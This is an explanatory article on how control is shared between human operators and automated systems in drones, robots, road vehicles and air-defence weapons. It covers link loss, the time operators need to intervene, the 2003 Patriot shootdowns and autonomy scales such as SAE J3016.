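# Where human remote control ends and machine autonomy begins in deployed systems

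## How people and machines share control of a remote system

The operator of a remotely controlled machine works from somewhere else, relying on what the machine's sensors send back. The two are connected usually by radio, and sometimes by satellite or cable. In 1877 Louis Brennan patented a torpedo that an operator steered through wires. Today people control drones, bomb-disposal robots, planetary rovers and some road vehicles from a distance. Nearly all of these machines also carry a computer that does part of the work, and how much it does varies between machines and from minute to minute on the same machine. The division of work between operator and computer matters for safety rules, for assigning blame after an accident and, with weapons, for determining whether a person chose the target.

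A small camera drone shows how people and machines can divide control. Suppose an engineer stands on a riverbank with a handheld controller and a screen, inspecting a bridge with a quadrotor, an aircraft that flies on four rotors. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, calls this an unmanned aircraft. ICAO's *Frequently used terms* applies that term whether a person fully controls the aircraft from another place or the aircraft follows a program without intervention.

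### What the drone's computer does

Engineers often describe a robot's work as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. For the bridge drone a slightly finer breakdown is more useful:

- **Stabilise:** keep the airframe at a steady tilt despite gusts.
- **Navigate:** work out where the drone is and fly it to a given point.
- **Detect objects:** pick out a cable, a bird or a crack in the camera image.
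- **Choose what to do:** go closer, wait, move to the next pier or go home.
- **Act:** do the thing the flight is for, which here means taking a photograph. On another machine it could mean closing a gripper or striking a target.

A robot's functions run at very different speeds. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures for a quadrotor. Object detection handles about 30 camera frames a second, while a three-dimensional map of the surroundings updates about twice a second. A planner revises the route about ten times a second, and the flight controller, which turns the route into motor commands, runs at around 200 cycles a second. A person can replace the planner but not the flight controller, because human reactions take a fifth of a second or more.

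A "manually flown" quadrotor is never wholly manual, although a fixed-wing aeroplane can be. According to AMA Flight School's *Stabilization systems and how they work*, early hobbyists could get a multirotor's basic controls working without gyroscopes, but the design was too unstable for anyone to fly. Quadrotor pilots still rely on automatic control, according to PX4's *Flight Modes (Developers)*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source autopilot. In Acro, its least assisted quadrotor mode, the pilot's sticks request a speed of rotation and the autopilot works the motors to produce it. For fixed-wing aeroplanes, the same software has a manual mode that passes the pilot's stick inputs straight through without stabilisation.

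The table shows how the work divides in six of the modes that PX4's *Flight Modes (Multicopter)* and its companion page describe.

| Mode | What the pilot supplies | What the autopilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Acro | Speed of rotation on each axis; throttle | Holds the rotation speed; does not level the drone |
| Stabilized | Tilt, speed of turn, throttle | Holds the tilt and levels the drone when the pilot lets go; the drone drifts with the wind |
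| Altitude | As in Stabilized, but the throttle sets climb or descent | Also holds height |
| Position | Movement over the ground, climb or descent, turn | Brakes to a stop and holds position when the pilot lets go |
| Mission | A flight plan, uploaded to the drone | Flies the plan |
| Return | At most the order to return | Climbs, flies to a safe place and lands |

A single inspection may use four of these, so a label for the whole aircraft conveys little. An aircraft may fly itself between waypoints while its pilot handles communication by hand, and it may cruise under automation but need hand-flying at take-off and landing. In *Autonomy and Automation*, a working paper for an ICAO panel, Shively (2017) calls it "imprecise and misleading" to describe such an aircraft as either manual or automated. Numbered scales of autonomy have had mixed success in classifying such aircraft.

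It also matters which function the machine has taken over. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that a machine which tracks a target that a person has already identified raises far fewer worries than one which finds the target and then hands the tracking to a person. In the bridge example, where the difference is harmless, the engineer can tap on a cable for the drone to keep in frame, or the drone can choose the cable itself. The camera and the flying may be identical whether the engineer or the drone chose the cable.

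### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Engineers have no agreed definitions of *automatic*, *automated* and *autonomous*. Roughly, an automatic function gives a fixed response to a fixed trigger, such as cutting the motors after landing. An automated function carries out a longer task by rules its designers set beforehand, such as flying a list of waypoints. An autonomous function works out its own course of action toward a goal, in conditions nobody specified in advance. Many writers treat *automatic* and *automated* as synonyms, and the disagreement is over what *autonomous* means.

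Gammelli and colleagues treat active decision-making as the mark of autonomy. They count a factory welding robot as automated, even though feedback constantly corrects its movements, because engineers arranged the whole workspace to prevent surprises. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio set a lower bar, which *The Start Button Problem* (2025) takes up. They call a machine automated if its execution is entirely settled in advance, and autonomous if its execution depends on input from the environment as it runs. By that definition, a car factory that works around a missing part is autonomous. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) sets a stricter standard and would call autonomous driving "automated driving", because people outside the system still set its goals and rules. Lundgren and Wood doubt that a clear technical line exists and prefer a sliding scale. They also trace some of the confusion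 to philosophy, where autonomy means the power to make genuine choices, whereas engineers mean only that a machine carries out a task without direct oversight.

Regulators have often asked instead whether the pilot can step in. EU drone law defines an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene" (EUR-Lex, 2025). *Autonomy A definitional Challenge in Drone Regulation* (Nawaz, 2022) shows that Australia's wording is similar. But the EU's aviation safety agency, in *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (EASA, 2020), explains the term by the use of artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen emergencies. The two tests can therefore classify the same drone differently. A drone that uses AI in this way but has a working override is autonomous only by the agency's test, while a simple drone that flies a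 fixed route with no override is autonomous only under the law.

If a bridge pier blocks the radio signal and the drone flies home by itself, the engineer cannot intervene, so on a literal reading of the EU text the flight becomes autonomous when the signal is lost. Shively's paper grew out of this problem. ICAO's manual had described autonomous operation as flight without pilot intervention and had placed autonomous aircraft outside its scope. This accidentally excluded every flight with a lost link, even though the manual discusses lost links in six chapters. Shively proposed considering the software as well. If it follows preset rules and always gives the same output for the same input, it counts as automation, whether the pilot can intervene, the link has dropped or the designers provided no way to intervene. If its behaviour is not reliably predictable, it counts as human-machine teaming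 while the pilot can intervene and as autonomy once the pilot cannot. Under *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions* from the UK regulator, the CAA, an automatic return home after link loss is also not an autonomous operation.

This seems right for a drone that retraces a stored route, but less so for one that uses a trained neural network to recognise what is in front of it. Such a network may well give the same output every time for the same input, which makes it rule-bound in Shively's sense, and still do something its designers never foresaw when the input is new. It would then be repeatable but not predictable, although Shively counts both as marks of automation.

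### Dividing the command

In *teleoperation*, a person at a distance continuously controls a machine, seeing through its sensors and commanding its movements. In *supervised autonomy*, the machine carries out a task by itself while a person watches and can step in. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ground robots, describes two arrangements in between. In safeguarded teleoperation, the robot checks each command and blocks dangerous ones but offers no alternative. In shared control, the robot also contributes to the movement, for instance by steering around a rock while the operator gives the general direction. The survey stresses that all four arrangements lie on a continuum and that real systems blend them.

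"Shared control" is also used more loosely. *Shared-Control Teleoperation Paradigms on a Soft Growing Robot Manipulator* (2021) uses it for the whole range of human-robot cooperation, including robots that work alone and give the user control only in difficult situations. In that sense, control can pass back and forth during a task. For example, the drone flies itself to the third pier, the engineer takes over to look under a joint, and the drone then resumes its route. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) applies the term to a car that executes a remote driver's commands only if they pass a safety check, which is closer to what Feng and colleagues call "safeguarded".

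*Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), a user study, compared handing over with blending on a telepresence robot, a mobile robot through which a distant person sees and moves about. In one condition, the robot drove itself until the operator pressed a button and took over. In the other, the operator's joystick modified the robot's path as it drove. The outcomes were similar, but only handing over has a distinct moment when command changes, which someone reconstructing an accident could find in a record of button presses.

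Supervision lets one person look after several machines, though it can still keep that person busy. In *MOSAIC*, Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026) put one operator in charge of five robots in a simulated lunar prospecting mission. The robots could generate tasks and divide them among themselves, carry out tasks the operator specified, or be driven directly. Although one robot failed completely, the team finished 82.3% of its assigned tasks, with an autonomy ratio of 86%. The operator's measured workload was 78.2%. It remains an open question whether a supervisor that busy could step in quickly enough.

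*Onboard fallback* is what the machine does by itself when the link, the operator or a component fails. The *link-loss default* is the fallback that someone has set in advance for link loss, such as stop, hold, return, land or continue. The bridge drone's default may be the same as a behaviour the engineer can order with a switch, so footage of the drone flying home does not show whether anyone ordered it. The name of a mode also does not establish what the drone will do without a pilot. PX4 lists Altitude Cruise among its manual modes, but the drone keeps its tilt after the pilot releases the sticks, and a user can disable the failsafe so that it continues along its path when no new inputs arrive.

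### The link

The *link* carries commands to the machine and sensor data back, usually over more than one channel. The application form in EASA's *UAS.SPEC.010 General provisions* has separate entries for control, telemetry (readings such as height and battery charge), video and the payload. Each can fail while the others keep working. If the video freezes while commands still arrive, the engineer can steer the drone but cannot see where it is going. If only the control channel fails, the engineer may watch the drone drift into a cable and be unable to stop it.

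How much a person can do over a link depends on its bandwidth and latency. *Bandwidth* is the amount of data the link carries per second. Stick commands need very little and live video needs a great deal, so a weak link tends to degrade the operator's view first. Designers can send something that needs less bandwidth than video, such as a map that marks ground as passable or impassable, but Feng and colleagues note that such a map doesn't show how risky the passable ground is. *Latency* is the delay between an event at the machine and its display to the operator, or between a command and its effect. If these two delays total half a second, a drone flying at ten metres per second travels five metres between the appearance of an obstacle and the first effect of a correction, not counting the operator's reaction time. Varying delays are worse than steady ones because the operator cannot learn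 to compensate for them.

The type of link sets most of these limits:

- **Direct radio** is cheap and quick, and it is what most camera drones use. It weakens with distance, and at the usual frequencies it needs a fairly clear path.
- **Satellite** links reach over the horizon. A geostationary satellite sits about 36,000 kilometres up, so a command takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and down again, and the picture takes as long to come back. Satellites in low orbit cut this to a small fraction.
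- **A mesh network** passes messages from one machine to the next. In an underground robotics contest that Oberacker and colleagues review, some teams used wheeled robots as mobile relays to reach into caves. Each relay adds some delay and takes a share of the capacity.
- **Optical fibre**, which the drone unwinds behind it, carries high-quality video with almost no delay, and radio jamming does not affect it, which explains its use in combat. The length of the spool limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break.

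Links fail for largely unrelated reasons. Terrain or a building may block the signal, the drone may fly out of range, other users may crowd the same frequencies, or a battery, antenna or ground station may fail. An adversary may jam the signal by flooding the frequency with noise, and Lundgren and Wood observe that such attacks often cover an area rather than target a particular machine. Jamming can also deny satellite positioning, which PX4's Return mode requires, so one attack may leave the drone without either remote control or a way to navigate home. Operators sometimes deliberately give up the ability to intervene by switching off their own transmitter, since a radio signal can reveal where they are.

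Most interruptions are short and harmless. *Link loss* is an interruption long enough that the machine treats its operator as absent, so someone has to choose the threshold. International aviation standards require an aircraft system to enter a "Lost C2 Link" state (C2 stands for command and control) once an interruption lasts too long, according to a conference document of the ITU, the UN agency that coordinates radio spectrum. The autopilot usually can't tell whether a jammer or a bridge pier caused the interruption, because it detects only that valid commands have stopped.

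If the drone hits a cable eight seconds after the signal faded, an investigator would want to know who or what set its course: the engineer with the sticks, the person who uploaded the route, or software that calculated a path around the pier. The investigator would then ask who could still have intervened, which depends on the state of each channel and the seconds available. If nobody could, the investigator would need to find out what the drone had been set to do and who set it.

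## Supervised autonomy and the time needed to intervene

A person could have stopped the bridge drone from hitting the cable only if the time left before impact was longer than the time they needed to intervene. The usual terms for supervision describe a person as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, meaning the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. These terms don't specify either length of time.

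### In, on and out of the loop

With a person *in the loop*, the machine stops and waits for a command before it acts. A person *on the loop* can override the machine but need not approve what it does. This arrangement is supervised autonomy, which *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) also calls supervisory control. With a person *out of the loop*, the machine acts without human input, or too fast for anyone to observe and correct it.

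Approval and veto differ in what happens when the operator does not respond. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off, a machine that needs approval does not act, whereas a machine subject only to a veto goes ahead.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces "human in the loop" to a 1965 review for NASA and argues that the US Department of Defense should stop using such terms. One problem is that whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop depends on which tasks the loop includes. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead while the driver steers. The driver is in the loop if it includes the whole task of driving, but on the loop if it includes only speed and distance. The same problem arises with the uncrewed "loyal wingman" aircraft that the US Air Force is developing, which would take general orders from a pilot in a nearby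 jet.

DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no minimum for what the person must contribute. An operator is in the loop whether they glance at a screen for half a second before pressing a button or study the evidence for ten minutes. DiNapoli would replace the terms with a standard of meaningful human control that applies from a system's development through its use. A narrower test is possible for the moment of supervision alone.

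### A test in seconds

Supervision is control only if the following holds:

**display delay + noticing + deciding + command delay + time to take effect < time left before irreversible harm**

Intervention time starts when the machine's sensors detect something that should make the operator step in. Suppose an armed drone flies at 30 metres per second towards a target that its computer has chosen, while an operator watches and can call off the attack. The figures in this example are illustrative.

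| Step | Seconds | Metres flown |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the operator | 0.2 | 6 |
| The operator notices the problem | 2.0 | 60 |
| The operator decides to intervene | 4.0 | 120 |
| The command reaches the drone | 0.2 | 6 |
| The drone breaks off | 1.5 | 45 |
| **Total** | **7.9** | **237** |

Within about 237 metres of the target, the operator's veto comes too late to stop the drone. If a child walks into view when the drone is 200 metres away, the command to break off reaches it with 8 metres left, but it needs 45 metres to do so. By the usual definition, the operator is on the loop throughout the flight, including this last stretch, when they can no longer change the outcome.

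The two radio delays add only 12 metres in total, while noticing and deciding add 180. A faster link would therefore help much less than an operator who was already alert to the problem. If that operator needed half a second to notice and one second to decide, the distance would fall to 102 metres. But an operator who took 20 seconds to decide would need more than 700 metres. Anyone judging whether a veto is real should use the times of slow operators as well as typical ones, because a veto that works at the average response time can still fail when the operator is slow.

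The camera also affects how much time the operator has to intervene. If the operator cannot tell a lorry from an ambulance on the camera picture until the drone is 150 metres away, only five seconds remain to object, and the typical operator in the table would react too late.

US policy on operator-supervised autonomous weapons requires that operators be able to halt an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. This implies a deadline, but the policy does not specify a time limit. A driverless car that stops safely and waits for advice from a remote assistant easily meets the same standard, because waiting does little harm.

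### What happens to an operator who only watches

Latency harms continuous steering more than it harms a veto. A command to stop is late only by the length of the delay, but steering consists of many small corrections, each of which depends on seeing the result of the last. MacKenzie and Ware (1993) had people select targets on a screen with a mouse. At a lag of 225 milliseconds, the longest tested, movements took 64% longer than with almost no lag, and errors rose by 214%. People who work a remote arm over still longer delays tend to make a short movement, then wait to see the result. This is a reason to let the machine steer while a person supervises, although supervision has its own delays.

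Endsley and Kiris (1995) ran an early experiment on how automation delays people who must take over when it fails. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions by following stored rules. Their level of control ranged from fully manual to fully automated, and then the expert system failed. Participants who had relied on full automation took longer to decide what to do. They had also lost *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. They had seen the relevant information but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to participants passively watching the system solve the problem instead of actively working through it themselves.

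Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. They had 26 people ride in a simulator at 70 miles an hour, sometimes while reading, and then asked them, without urgency, to take over. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The longest times would probably have been shorter in an emergency, but drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic.

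Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested that understanding. They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judge their relative speeds. Errors in placing the cars stopped shrinking once the clips reached 7 to 12 seconds, but judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Six seconds to notice and decide, as in the drone example, may therefore be more than enough for an operator who has been following the scene closely but too little for one whose attention has just returned to it.

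These were laboratory tasks with volunteers over short sessions. Operators of real systems may watch for hours or days while nothing happens. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant for that long. More training helps only to a limited extent. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that interfaces contribute to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's recommendations, even in highly trained pilots.

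### One operator, several machines

An operator who supervises several machines also has to divide the available seconds among them. Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle with a measure called *fan-out*:

**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

*Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the operator needs to set it going again. If a mapping robot needs 20 seconds of instruction and then works alone for 100, the operator can instruct five others while it works. The number of robots one operator can run, called *fan-out*, is then 100 ÷ 20 + 1, or six.

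In the lunar prospecting trial by Oberacker and colleagues, the operator was busy for 78.2% of the final 40-minute run, much more than the fan-out formula predicts. The run used four robots because water damage had disabled the fifth. The autonomy ratio was 86%, which means that a robot needed the operator for 14% of its working time on average. That implies a fan-out of about seven, so four robots should have left the operator idle for much of the run.

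A breakdown of the operator's time explains most of the gap. Driving robots by hand took 31.4% of the run and troubleshooting took 19.5%, and both count as interaction in the autonomy ratio. Watching the robots took another 27.3%, which the ratio leaves out. Dividing the whole workload among the four robots gives nearly a fifth of the operator's time for each, which lowers the limit from seven robots to about five. Even with five, the operator would have had no spare time for emergencies. Oberacker and colleagues want a lower workload on longer missions so that the operator stays attentive when something fails, and they recommend adding a second person to do the hand driving. They plan a larger team of about ten robots with two or three operators.

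Part of this workload came from faults specific to the trial. The damaged robot was the one that detected rocks automatically, so the operator had to mark targets by hand, and another robot had software problems. But a supervisor's job is largely to deal with faults, so an estimate based on fault-free operation overstates how many machines one person can supervise.

Fan-out also assumes that the robots need attention one at a time. A mapping robot that has to wait only loses time, but an armed drone keeps flying. If the operator in the earlier example first spends ten seconds on another aircraft, the time needed to intervene rises from 7.9 to 17.9 seconds. The drone flies 537 metres in that time, so the operator can't veto an attack that begins any closer to the target. Two drones that approach their targets together may both need attention in the same few seconds, however little they need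 on average. A claim that one person can supervise ten weapons should therefore state how many can reach the critical stage at once.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members, although operators were at the controls and could in principle have prevented both shootdowns. The Patriot tracks objects in the air and launches missiles at those it classifies as hostile. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can also abort a missile in flight.

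The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier US system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft could be in the way. Hawley argues that the mode was poorly suited to the crowded airspace in which the Patriot operates. The Army initially told crews not to use it, but during the 1991 Gulf War they switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, and its apparent success led the Army to rely on it.

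The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), states that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The crew fired, but if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

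A minute is more than seven times the 7.9 seconds in the drone example, but the crew had almost no information that could contradict the computer. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because its programmers had based them on the many types in use worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A second, unencrypted identification check was unavailable because nobody had loaded its codes into the battery. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew spoke to headquarters through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture. They failed the test at the noticing stage because nothing on the screen looked wrong.

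After this, commanders wanted a chance to check again before any launch. They kept the system in automatic mode but ordered batteries to hold their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile, the interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor shot it down. CBS News identified the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White and placed the shootdown near Karbala.

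The safeguard had put a person in the loop, but that person triggered the launch without knowing it. The missile could still be aborted in flight, and an Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

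*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture in which crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Tests before the war had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training did not cover this. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

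Missiles were also rare compared with friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in a campaign with some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. If a system mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would raise about ten false alarms and nine real ones. The actual record was better, with two mistaken engagements out of eleven, but a crew trained to expect missiles had little reason to suspect that any alarm was false.

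The same board judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board blamed the shootdowns partly on an operating method designed for heavy missile attacks, and recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley is less sure that this would be enough. *Patriot Wars* calls a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system", whatever formal powers the crew has.

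### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if Congress was notified. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. A separate certification scheme would require suppliers to document, before the government awards a contract, how a system was trained and where it is likely to fail.

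ARI argues that operators under time pressure tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, and that with less than about three seconds they cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation. Training and better displays don't help if operators have no time to use them. A legal minimum time would also require a military that wanted to remove the human decision to say so and justify it. In many attacks the minimum would cause little difficulty, because a person who only authorises targets need not steer the weapon, and a few seconds seldom matter when the target is a building or a parked vehicle.

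ARI calls five seconds a conservative minimum and accepts that it does not guarantee meaningful oversight, but its evidence better supports a longer period. ARI cites the traffic-scene experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter to show that understanding improves up to about seven seconds and only slowly afterwards. That is roughly right for the positions of cars, but judgements of their speed kept improving for as long as the clips lasted. ARI also states that the operator in the Tornado incident had less than ten seconds, citing Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, which contains no such figure. The British inquiry put the time at about a minute. If a minute was not enough for a crew with poor information and a habit of trusting the system, five seconds would not have been enough either.

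Other shootdowns suggest that time is only part of the problem. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, examined several involving air-defence systems. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* destroyed an Iranian airliner four minutes after it appeared on radar. The crew had misread the climbing aircraft as descending, while the crew of another American ship, with the same radar data, concluded that it was not behaving like a combat aircraft. In 2020 an Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner reportedly had about ten seconds to interpret their data. They tried to get authorisation from their superiors but could not get through. A delay would have helped them only if it had been long enough to restore contact.

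The main objection to a fixed delay comes from missile defence, where waiting can itself cause irreversible harm. Hawley criticises the Patriot's automatic mode, but he considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too fast for a person to approve each step. A large salvo could overwhelm operators who tried to. The Army's experience supports this. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this in effect took the Patriot out of the fight, since there is often no time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done.

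The exemption for time-critical defence answers this objection, but it would probably cover Patriot, the system whose failures ARI uses to make its case. Both Patriot batteries fired at what their computers had classified as incoming missiles. A rule with this exemption would probably not have changed either engagement, so those crews would have needed better identification and training instead of a longer wait.

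The proposal would have more effect on weapons that attack, but how much depends on its wording. ARI says the rule would make human approval the norm, but also that it would preserve some possibility of intervention. If the weapon may fire when five seconds pass without an objection, the operator has only a veto. In the drone example, noticing and deciding take six seconds, so the veto would expire before the operator could use it. If the weapon must wait for an answer, five seconds is the minimum time for deliberation, and a slow operator delays the attack but keeps control of it. A weapon that has lost its link cannot receive an answer, so it would have to abandon the attack or rely on a waiver granted beforehand.

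## What autonomy scales measure

Engineers have written many scales of automation since the 1970s, and most run from full human control at the bottom to full machine control at the top. On the best-known scale, a weapon that waits for the operator's approval before firing is at Level 5, and one that fires unless the operator objects is at Level 6. But the scales measure different things. A high number may mean that the computer makes the decisions, that the job is hard, that nobody needs to stand by in case of failure, or that someone has given the machine permission to work alone.

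### Ten levels of deciding

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Computers were becoming small and cheap enough to take over parts of this work. With one experimental arm, an operator could record the movements for taking a nut off a bolt and later have the arm repeat them at the press of a button. Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels to describe arrangements like this, which fall between steering the arm and leaving it alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reworded the levels in 2000, and their version is paraphrased below.

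| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
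| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Different parts of the scale measure different things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the options, and Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the person does not respond. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer tells the person after it acts, so a machine can move from Level 7 to Level 9 without performing its task any better.

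If a Level 6 machine loses its link, it acts when the time to object runs out, unless its designers made it treat link loss as an objection. Either design would be rated Level 6.

Small changes in wording also change a machine's level. In the version above, the computer does nothing at Level 1. In the version on PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, at Level 1 the human does the whole task "except for actual operation by machine". Under that wording, a machine that carries out a job after a person has made every decision could still be at Level 1.

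### A level for each function

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reworded the list and also divided a machine's work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* records that the title of their ten-level table refers to "Decision and Action Selection", which is only one of the four. People who quote a level for a whole machine are therefore applying a scale for one function to all four.

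The bridge drone might photograph every surface by itself and highlight possible cracks, let the engineer choose which ones to inspect more closely, and then fly there unaided. Its automation would be high for acquiring information, analysing it and carrying out the action, but low for making the decision. Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to set each level by considering first its effect on the operator's workload, awareness and skills, and then the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

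The four functions also help explain how a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado in 2003. The crew chose to fire, so that decision had a low level of automation, but this gave little protection because the analysis behind it was highly automated and wrong.

### Mission, surroundings and independence

Neither version of the ten levels accounts for how hard the job is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to include this, and began a series of workshops in 2003. The first brought together people from more than 20 government organisations who worked with uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submersibles. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes the result, which has three axes: the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment and the machine's independence from people.

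*Autonomy levels*, an online robotics text, describes ALFUS as a model for combining the results of several tests into a level, not as a test itself. A single score therefore depends on how much weight each axis gets. A rescue robot that crosses a rubble pile under close human guidance could get the same score as a mower that cuts a flat lawn unaided. Huang and colleagues list the weights among the framework's issues, along with overlap between the axes and the difference between a machine's nominal level and its level at a given instant. The working group also renamed its central idea from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability".

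### Why fallback divides Levels 3 and 4 for road vehicles

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, publishes the usual scale for road vehicles in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. The scale grades the roles that a design gives to the person and to the automation, both in driving and in dealing with failures.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback |
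|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to take over |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System | System | System |

A Level 4 system works only in the conditions its designers chose, such as certain streets in dry weather, while a Level 5 system works wherever a human could drive.

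The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car may be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in a car park. It also depends on the roles intended for the driver and the system, not on how well they perform them, so a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking does not raise the level, because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

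At Level 3, the system drives, but the design relies on a person to take over when something fails or the car reaches the edge of its permitted conditions. At Level 4, the system must handle these situations itself and reach a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop. A Level 3 car may also stop in its lane if the person does not respond, but it is still Level 3 because its design relies on that person. According to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the 2021 revision clarified that Level 3 can include some automated fallback.

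Remote driving does not count as automation because SAE International's scale grades what the automation does, regardless of where the driver sits. Someone who steers a car through cameras and a mobile network has the same role as someone behind the wheel, so an empty car that a person drives from an office is at Level 0 if no automation is in use. SAE advises against the terms "unmanned", "autonomous" and "self-driving".

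A remote person can still affect a vehicle's level of automation. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) gives the example of a driverless vehicle that needs help getting past an obstacle. If a remote person drives it past, the vehicle is at Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, the person is giving *remote assistance* and the vehicle is at Level 4. The Level 3 grade is debatable if the vehicle had already stopped safely by itself, because the remote driver is then restarting the trip rather than rescuing it. Remote assistance nevertheless remains a category, and SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) gives guidance on training the people who provide it.

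For a car with nobody inside, the difference between Levels 3 and 4 is largely whether the car can complete its fallback after losing its connection to a remote driver. A Level 4 car can, but a Level 3 car cannot if it relies on the remote driver as its fallback.

### A scale of permission

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a scheme that grades what robots are permitted to do in workplaces, hospitals and homes. They argue that companies and their customers treat a successful demonstration as proof that a robot should do the job. A robot that can give an injection does not automatically have permission to give one. A site operator grants permission for one robot to do one kind of task at one site, and the scheme assigns a level to each permission, so the same robot might work alone in a warehouse and under supervision in a care home.

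The levels are teleoperated (A0), assisted execution (A1), supervised task autonomy (A2), conditional autonomy (A3), limited high autonomy (A4) and open autonomy (A5). Eide and Holt provide no way to qualify for A5, because they think that no available evidence could justify a robot working without supervision or limits. Below that, the highest permissible level depends on how closely the task involves people:

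| Contact with people | Highest level |
|---|---|
| None, or working nearby and talking to people | A4, if the other conditions allow |
| Physical help, such as lifting a person | A2, with live supervision |
| Clinical actions | A1, as an instrument of a health worker |

How a robot learns also limits the level it can reach. The limit is A4 for a robot whose software stays fixed or changes only through controlled updates, A3 for one that learns on site, and A2 for one that learns from a whole fleet unless each site controls the changes. Good performance in a factory does not count as evidence towards permission in a care home, nor does good performance in a care home count towards permission in a private house.

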